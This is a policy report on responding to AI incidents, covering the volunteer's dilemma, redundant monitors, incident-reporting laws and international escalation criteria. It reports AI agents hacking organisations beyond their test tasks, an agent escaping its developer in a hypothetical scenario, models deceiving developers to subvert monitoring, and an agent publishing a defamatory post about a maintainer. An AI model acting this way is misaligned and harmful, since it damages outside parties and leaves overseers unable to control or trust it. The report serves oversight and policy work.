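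Something similar happened in the English Channel ten years later. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a British public investigation, examined the deaths of more than 30 people whose dinghy sank on 24 November 2021. At 2.27 a.m. the coastguard in Dover broadcast a mayday relay, which obliges all ships nearby to respond. Dover's coordinator was counting on a French warship, the *Flamant*, which was about 15 minutes away. He told the French coastguard that it was the closest government vessel, but did not know that he could ask them to send it. The *Flamant* never responded, for reasons that French prosecutors are still investigating, and the British ship that did go was 40 minutes away.

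The inquiry concluded that the *Flamant* could have saved many more of the passengers, possibly all. It also blamed understaffing in Dover and a common belief there that callers exaggerated, so confusion about who should act was only one of several causes. Still, in both cases the coastguard broadcast an alert to every ship in the area but never asked for the nearest one to be sent. Hugging Face's public disclosure in July 2026 had a similar weakness, because nobody had the job of following up with individual developers.

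### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with this structure. Suppose N bodies learn of an incident. If at least one acts, each gets a benefit b, but any body that acts also loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. Each body would act if it were sure that no other would, and would hold back if it were sure that another would act.

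The bodies are identical and decide at the same moment without talking, so the natural solution is one in which all of them hold back with the same probability, q. A body that acts gets b − c for certain. A body that holds back gets b unless all N − 1 others hold back too, and the chance of that is q^(N−1). A body will only leave its choice to chance if both options are worth the same to it:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

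so q^(N−1) = c/b, and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N hold back, which has the probability

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If acting costs a fifth of what it brings to each body, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, each body becomes less likely to act, and, surprisingly, so does the group as a whole. The bodies hold back just often enough that, for any one of them, the chance of all the others failing to act is exactly c/b, here 20%, however many others there are. The chance that nobody acts is that 20% multiplied by the body's own chance of holding back, which rises with N, so total failure approaches 20% in very large groups. Nor does a body benefit from having others share the responsibility,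 since it gets b − c on average, the same as if it always acted itself.

The cost of acting matters at least as much as the number of bodies. With ten bodies, halving c/b from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the chance that none of them acts from 17% to about 8%. Governments could reduce this cost, for example by promising to reimburse whoever acts or by protecting those who act in good faith from lawsuits.

Naming one body in advance changes the outcome. The game also has N solutions in which exactly one body acts and the rest rely on it, and once a body is named, everyone knows which of these to expect. If the named body believes the others will leave the matter to it, it expects b − c from acting and nothing otherwise, so it acts. The others have no reason to step in. In theory this works without penalties, but the named body must be functioning, which Tripoli's centre was not, and b must exceed c.

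That last condition is probably the model's weakest assumption. A rescue saves the passengers, but the state that performs it pays for the ship and may have to take them in. If c is larger than b for every body, nobody acts however many bodies there are, even if the total benefit to all of them is far greater than c. In that case, a body named as responsible also needs funding or a duty that somebody enforces.

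Other assumptions are easier to relax. Real officials can phone each other or see whether someone has already acted. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) showed that players who can observe each other must decide how long to wait. The danger is then delay, which can be as bad as nobody acting if an AI agent is spreading by the hour. Each body that acts may also lighten the burden on the others. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models this case and finds that a larger group can be more likely to succeed, provided that the burden is low enough to begin with.

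### What people do in experiments

Psychologists had studied bystanders before Diekmann described the game. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure and found that people were less likely to report it when they thought more people were present. But each group had only one real participant, and the rest were assistants. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) pointed out in *Yes, I'll do it* that the experiment therefore could not show whether larger groups as a whole were less likely to get help for the victim.

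Kopányi-Peuker tested that with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Of the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when it cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. All 16 groups of 15 or more had one. Diekmann's formula predicts a volunteer in only about half of the groups of 15 at €5, and in about a fifth at €8.

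Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer. A re-analysis of their data, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, fitted a model in which people sometimes make mistakes. Its estimated volunteering rates fall from 67% in groups of two to 20% in groups of twelve, which imply that nobody volunteers about 11% of the time in a pair and 7% in a group of twelve. With the same payoffs, Diekmann's formula puts the chance that nobody volunteers at 6% in a pair and 22% in a group of twelve.

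*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) provides the evidence closest to ordinary work. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people online to check forum comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do another round. One volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size made a difference only in an additional experiment, where the researchers told workers the extra round had no purpose beyond the money.

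These results are good news for incident response, since emergency staff presumably think their work has a purpose. The results suggest that the formula exaggerates the danger of large numbers, and that a large group is more likely to waste effort than to do nothing. In Kopányi-Peuker's largest group, about 22 of 103 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have done. In a team of 300 online workers, more than 150 would have repeated the same job.

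However, the experiments leave out much of what went wrong in the Mediterranean. Volunteering meant pressing a button or doing a few minutes' work, and it always succeeded. Participants could not use a map to argue that the job was someone else's, as happened with Tripoli, or do a small part of it, such as forwarding a fax, and feel that they had contributed. Most of the experiments also gave them no chance to wait. When Babcock and colleagues gave three-person groups two minutes for someone to volunteer, 84% of the groups succeeded, but about two-thirds of those did so only at the last moment, according to Kopányi-Peuker's review.

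The number of AI bodies is therefore probably not a problem in itself. The bigger risks are that acting is burdensome and that the rules give each body a defensible reason to think another body is responsible.

### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opened with a pilot who landed safely with a damaged rudder because other parts of the aircraft could make up for it, and he thought public agencies needed similar reserves. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he added that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, presumably because it would have nothing to check its work against.

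If three monitors each miss 20% of AI incidents and fail independently of each other, all three miss an incident only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. A government may find it easier to set up three such monitors than to build one that misses fewer than 1%.

But monitors rarely fail independently. Suppose that a quarter of each monitor's misses have a shared cause that blinds all three at once. That accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 15 remain independent. The chance that all three miss an incident is then roughly

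0.05 + 0.15³ = 0.053, or about 5%

This is still much better than 20%, but more than six times as bad as the simple calculation suggested. Adding more monitors of the same kind barely helps, because even a hundred of them would miss the 5%.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, made such common causes one of his three main objections to adding guards at nuclear sites. An additional guard can also be the insider who lets the thieves in. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when commercial AI models refused to analyse its attack log. Three response teams that relied on those models would all have been stuck, while a fourth using a different kind of model could have continued. Having responders with different tools and sources of evidence therefore matters more than having many responders. A developer's logs,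 a victim's network sensors and a cloud company's billing records, for example, are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Sagan's other two objections concerned how people behave when they have backups. One was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. A developer, for example, might release a model sooner because several authorities were watching it. The other was shirking, in which guards who know that others are watching may pay less attention. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, except that each guard chooses how much effort to make instead of whether to act. But it would take a lot of shirking to cancel out the benefit of extra monitors. If three monitors miss incidents independently, each would have to miss more than 58% of them before the three together did worse than one monitor that misses 20%. If the misses share causes, the threshold is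 lower.

Shirking also depends on what the agencies want. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies choose their own effort and may not share the politician's aims. Extra agencies can help when none of them shares those aims. They help less when one agency shares them, because the others can leave the work to it, and several agencies may then achieve less than one. For AI, this suggests that a second monitor is most useful where the first has a reason to ignore problems, as a developer might with its own product.

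The calculations also leave out the work of matching up reports from overlapping monitors. If three monitors each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of quiet days, there will be at least one false alarm on about 14% of those days. In the Channel, the British coastguard, Border Force and the French coastguard each kept a separate list of boats, and helicopter crews spent flying hours working out whether the boats they found were the ones reported. On the night of the sinking, Dover's coordinator mistook another boat for the missing one. Everyone believed the case was closed, and the coastguard went more than six hours without searching, while some passengers were probably still alive in the water.

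### Tasks to duplicate and tasks to assign

Having several bodies watch for incidents helps because only one needs to notice and an extra watcher does little harm, but ordering a shutdown is different. Suppose that three bodies each miss 20% of real emergencies and mistake 5% of harmless events for emergencies. They could share the decision in three simple ways.

| Who can order the shutdown | Real emergencies in which nobody stops the system | Harmless events that lead to a shutdown |
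|---|---|---|
| One named body | 20% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 0.8% | 14% |
| All three together | 49% | About 0.01% |

These figures assume that the bodies make their mistakes independently and each acts on its own judgement. Letting any one of them order the shutdown looks best if a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm. But once acting is a burden, this arrangement lets each body wait for the others, and the 0.8% is no longer reliable. The bodies could also give conflicting orders, with one telling a cloud company to wipe its servers while another wants the evidence kept. Requiring all three to agree is worse, because each can block the others, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

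A better arrangement is for several teams to assess the incident separately and send their findings to one body, which decides. That body will miss fewer emergencies than if it assessed incidents alone, and the companies will receive only one order. The same reasoning can apply to the other tasks in a response.

| Task | Several performers or one? |
|---|---|
| Detect | Several, with different kinds of monitoring |
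| Report | Anyone can send a report, but one office must receive it and match duplicates |
| Judge severity | Two or three teams working separately, so that errors show up as disagreements |
| Declare an emergency | One |
| Choose a lead | One choice, ideally made before the incident |
| Contain | One body gives the order, and each company carries it out on its own machines |
| Warn the public | One agreed account, which many outlets repeat |
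| Help victims | Several, with a shared list of who is helping whom |
| Investigate | One body secures the evidence, and several can analyse it |
| Learn | Everyone |

A body that is solely responsible for a task is a single point of failure, as Libya's rescue centre was in 2011. The remedy is to name a deputy that takes over if the first body does not answer within a fixed time. This deadline determines whose turn it is to act, so neither body can wait indefinitely for the other. If each is out of reach 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are out of reach only 1% of the time. To keep those reasons unrelated, the two should not share a phone system or public holidays.

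Handovers need a rule as well. Rome sent its messages without getting anyone to agree to take the case, and Naples forwarded Rome's fax without asking for confirmation of receipt, so each sender could believe that someone else was now responsible. The maritime guidelines contain the right principle: the first body to hear of an incident keeps the case until another body accepts it. A similar rule for AI incidents would have to be binding and require the sender to keep calling until another body accepts the case.

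## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how soon

One of OpenAI's agents broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. The company has since apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) also describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked.

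The EU, China and California already require companies to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. But the AI laws among these mostly apply only after serious harm, and none of the laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn foreign governments, except within the EU. States accepted a duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents in 1986.

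### The reporting laws

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Can the report go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU AI Office | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, to regulators in countries that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
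| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly to national authorities where the incident occurred | "Serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days | As for Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The law lists only American recipients |
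| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | No duty to send it |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to the state | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | No duty to send it |
| China's cyber incident reporting measures (since November 2025) | Network operators in China, to the cyber authorities | "Relatively major" cyber incident or worse | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | No procedure for it |

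### The European Union

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm: a death or severe damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and severe damage to property or the environment. The AI system must have led to the harm, directly or indirectly, so near misses do not count.

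Article 55 gives no number of days. The deadlines come from a code that OpenAI and several competitors have signed. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these limits:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
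- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The 15-day clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), and the other limits work in much the same way. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach more than a week after they broke in, so its five days would have begun only then. Mätzler reported that the AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other firms' models, so it might learn of some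 incidents sooner.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office for systems that the Office supervises. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission. The provider usually has up to 15 days to report, but only two for a "widespread infringement". The definition quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance includes unlawful conduct that harms people in at least two member states besides the one where it began. Spread to countries outside the EU does not shorten the deadline.

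The article applies to little so far. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on sale by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. The delay did not affect the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

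The extra time could be used to improve the guidance. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system fails once, for one reason. Several agents from different companies could cause harm together without any provider recognising the incident as its own.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of realising that its agents were responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable, although future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the German think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably was not reportable.

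Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes such research models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On this reading, a company has the fewest duties when it is testing its most capable models with their safeguards off. Küsters considers the gap structural because the most demanding tests come before release. He points out that aviation's accident investigators also cover test flights.

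But the exemption may not settle the case, because the agents also ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) distinguishes Sol from the unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had reporting duties for it, though the company could reply that a test version without the usual safety filters was not the product it sold. A weaker argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act means planned trials, and nobody planned this one. The AI Office does not seem to regard testing as outside its authority. According to Constantin, in its first requests for information, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

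Even if the Act covered the models, the harm may have been too small to count as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of the four listed harms, but that European Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that ignored them would risk a fine, though it might win in court.

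Küsters seems to be right about the unreleased model, judging by the wording. The case for a duty to report is stronger for Sol, if it was on the market and the Commission is right about cyber breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the Commission's current investigation raises the same question. Küsters wants the Commission to spell out how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, which would be quicker than waiting for a court to decide.

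Companies sometimes report incidents when they may not have to. OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not fit the incident into any of the four categories. One reason OpenAI reported it may be that the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis also found that the Act never mentions near misses and the code mentions them three times, as information that helps a company identify risks and decide when to reassess its safety measures. The company does not have to report near misses, so the AI Office may never hear of an agent that almost escaped.

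### The American states

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has escaped, according to Fischer and Presta. Any clear requirement in the US would therefore have to come from state law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) listed only China and the EU as having mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California introduced its own six months later.

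Arnold and Llerena, writing for the research group LawAI, analyze the laws of California, New York and Illinois together because all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

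The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all of these conditions:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve their task. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
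- OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
- The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, because a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from mass injury.

A developer would often need a full investigation to know whether it had to report an incident, although reporting is meant to start one. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much an event would change the government's understanding of the risk, and they would always require reports of model theft and loss of control.

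A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, and the leading developers have already seen tens of thousands of cases of agents misbehaving. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports and, for urgent ones, send a brief notice first and the details later. That seems workable, but at first the developer will have to decide which incidents are urgent.

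The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will not help with incidents that fall outside the definition. A report also may not reach everyone who needs it. California's law allows the state to pass reports to its governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, so a warning to Australia would presumably have to go through the federal government. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI, even with federal officials who may need it. Article 78(5) of the EU's Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only once the two sides have agreed on how to protect it, which would be hard to negotiate during an incident.

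### China

China has the shortest deadlines. Measures that its cyberspace administration issued in September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial authorities. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and must also tell the police. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

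These rules apply whether or not AI is involved, so an AI agent's attack on a Chinese hospital could trigger them. But they are written for operators whose own networks or data are harmed, so a Chinese developer whose agent attacked a company abroad would probably not have to report it under these rules if the developer's own systems were unharmed.

China also has emergency response guidelines specifically for generative AI, dating from September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. However, the cyber measures contain no procedure for telling other governments, and China's Data Security Law forbids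 companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official permission.

A report made within four hours will be incomplete, but a complete one may come too late to help contain the incident. Even if OpenAI had known of the breach on 12 July, a report on the fifteenth day would have arrived on 27 July, about a week after OpenAI began stopping the tests.

### How many reports one incident can require in the EU

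Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer, exploits a flaw in a commercial program, and gets into a cloud company's servers. From there it gets into a bank, where it interrupts payments and copies customers' records. If the incident is serious enough under each law, four companies would have to send five initial reports between them.

| EU law | Who reports | To whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
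| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer | AI Office | 5 days, under the code |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The bank | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after rating the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The bank | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS2, the cybersecurity directive | The cloud company | National cyber team or regulator | 24 hours |
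| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the flawed program | National cyber team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |

DORA, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act each require two further reports as the facts become clearer, and the AI code requires a final one. These bring the total to at least 12, not counting notices to customers or extra filings in other member states. It would drop to nine if the Cyber Resilience Act did not apply. That law covers flaws that a "malicious actor" exploits, and it is unclear whether an AI agent acting without anyone's direction counts as one.

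The AI Act limits some of this repetition. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that one event can trigger duties under several laws, but the Act is meant to prevent reporting fatigue. Under Article 73, a provider of certain high-risk systems that already has equivalent duties under another law only has to report infringements of fundamental rights. This will save companies some paperwork, but an AI authority may not be told about a cyberattack that was reported to a financial supervisor.

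Several of the reports would contain different evidence, so merging them into one would lose information. The bigger problem is recognizing that they describe the same incident, because the bank might report an unknown intruder and the developer a test that went wrong, and no single office receives both.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, where a company could file one report that would go to every authority entitled to it. The proposal covered NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and two other laws, but not the AI Act, so the developer in this example would have to report separately even if the portal is built as proposed. The portal also depends on changes to NIS2. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explained in August 2026 that lawmakers had fast-tracked the AI part of the package but were still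 negotiating the amendments to NIS2 and the GDPR.

### The OECD's common format

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which lists 29 items a report could contain, such as what happened, how severe the harm was, who was affected and what kind of system was involved. If the bank and the developer both used it, an analyst could compare their reports more easily and might notice that they described the same agent. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work.

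However, the format does not require anyone to report, sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports, and no government has to pass them on. The OECD's own monitor draws on news coverage, so it is not a substitute. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach carries a warning that the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. A government could learn of an incident from such an entry, but it could not treat the entry as notice from another state.

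### The nuclear convention of 1986

On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactivity that had drifted from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours and announced the accident only that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. More than 120 have since joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

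The duty applies when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It works as follows:

1. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also notify the IAEA itself.
2. The IAEA must immediately inform its members, the convention's other parties and any other state that may be affected.
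3. The first state must keep sending information, including the suspected cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken or planned.
4. Every party must name a contact point that can be reached at all hours, and the IAEA must have one too.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours and has no penalties. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them. A government can also stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility.

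AI has no equivalent. The closest is the EU's reporting chain, in which national authorities must tell the Commission about serious incidents with high-risk systems, but it doesn't extend beyond the EU. Elsewhere, a foreign government usually depends on the developer to contact it, as Australia did.

Copying the convention would not be enough, because a government that licenses a reactor is likely to hear quickly when it fails, but may know nothing about a test inside an AI company. A treaty would therefore need national laws that require developers to report incidents to their governments first, including escapes that have not yet hurt anyone. Detection from abroad would also be harder, because investigators can trace ruthenium using wind patterns, but an agent's attack may look like any other hacker's. And since an agent can reach servers anywhere, it would often be safer to notify every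 party than to guess which countries are at risk.

The list of contact points is the easiest part to copy. Governments could exchange phone numbers that someone answers at night, and give them to the leading developers, without first agreeing on what counts as a serious incident. OpenAI could then have sent its warning to one of these contacts instead of a public inbox, though a rule would still have been needed to make it do so promptly.

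## Deciding that an incident is an international emergency

After a warning reaches foreign governments, someone still has to decide whether the incident is an international emergency. That requires conditions for escalating an incident to a higher or international level, and someone with the authority to decide that an incident meets them. Governments have settled both for epidemics. For AI, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed detailed conditions in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* but left open who would apply them.

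### How the WHO declares a health emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, leave the final decision to one person, the WHO's Director-General. The procedure works as follows:

1. A country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus or a new subtype of human influenza.
2. For other events, national officials answer four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations. Is the event serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Could it spread internationally? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment.
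3. If the Director-General thinks the event is an emergency, the WHO consults the country. If the two sides have not agreed within 48 hours, the process goes ahead anyway.
4. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General. It should include at least one expert whom the affected country has nominated. The country can present its views but cannot have the meeting postponed.
5. The Director-General decides. If the decision is to declare an emergency, the WHO recommends health measures to its members, which are free to ignore them.

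The formal term, "public health emergency of international concern", means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

Two features of this procedure would suit AI incidents. First, officials can report an outbreak before they know its cause. The victim of an AI incident may not know the cause either, as when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Second, the WHO can ask a country about unofficial reports without waiting for its government to report the outbreak, and the country must reply within 24 hours.

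Even with a clear procedure, the WHO took months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The committee also continues its work after a declaration. In November 2026, the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on the current Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after another committee meeting.

When COVID-19 emerged, the regulations did not define a pandemic, and the WHO and its members were slow to respond, according to Think Global Health. In 2024 the members added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which has been in force since September 2025. It covers a communicable disease that has spread widely, overwhelms health systems and causes substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of each is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole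 governments. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 relies on the same declaration, so two bodies do not have to rule on the same outbreak.

The members rejected a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. In 2018, the main humanitarian agencies had already replaced a three-level system with a single choice of whether to scale up their response. More levels let officials match the response more closely to the event, but also give them more to disagree about.

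### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. It is meant to help the public understand how serious an event is, and a rating does not by itself trigger any action. Gomez and colleagues point out that the duty to notify other countries depends on whether radioactive material could cross a border, not on the rating.

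This separation is useful because a reliable rating takes time. At Fukushima in March 2011, Japan began evacuating people on the first day but did not give the accident the top rating until a month later. A similar scale for AI could help journalists and the public compare incidents, but governments should not wait for a rating before acting.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues drew on the health regulations, nuclear safety, banking and several other fields to develop criteria that officials would work through in order. The criteria lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries or developers should receive information or help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

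| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? | Discard if clearly not |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of system, such as military AI? | Discard if so |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop the system? | Escalate if any answer is yes |
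| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| 6. Spread | Has the incident harmed at least two countries, or does stopping its spread require action abroad? | Escalate if so; alert for some milder cases |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if so |
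| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm that could happen elsewhere? | Alert if so |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who has them can run a copy. The team modelled its third criterion on the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report.

The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
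| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Grok made sexual images without consent | Escalate | A pattern that spread across at least 12 jurisdictions |
| A platform for AI agents exposed its database | Alert | Researchers found the flaw before any known misuse |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Many cases worldwide, including deaths |
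| An AI agent defamed a programmer | Alert | Limited harm, but it could recur on a larger scale |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI did not alert police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | No sign that AI had helped cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
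| A Russian network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Lasting damage to models used worldwide |

Five incidents were therefore serious enough to escalate, but the last is part of the influence campaign, so the test contains only four separate escalations. The team also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. Without an independent list of correct answers, the test can show where the rules are unclear but not how accurate they are.

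The paper gives two accounts of the Grok case. In one, the images crossed the severity threshold once the team assessed them together. In the other, they only reached level 3, and the incident escalated because it had spread across borders. The team had months to think and still reached two answers, so officials in different countries will probably disagree more during an emergency.

### The defamatory agent and the ricin plot

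In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

The case led only to an alert because the team judged that the developer could still intervene. But the third criterion requires a *confirmed* ability to stop the system, and that seems hard to confirm without knowing who the operator or developer was. Taken literally, the criterion would have made one hostile blog post an international emergency. An alert was a sensible response, so the wording seems to be at fault. The trigger for stolen weights applies only to dangerous models, and the trigger for loss of control could be limited in a similar way, for example to agents that can copy themselves or break into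 other systems.

The ricin plot raises the opposite concern. Indian authorities made arrests in November 2025, before any attack, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. The team discarded the case because nobody had shown that he had used AI. If a model's help had been confirmed, the case would have escalated immediately. However, under the team's own rules for the first criterion, a case should stay open while AI's role is unclear. Police and the developer would hold the relevant chat records, and neither is likely to publish them quickly. The team suggested a "hold for investigation" status, which would be better than discarding a possible mass poisoning for lack of evidence.

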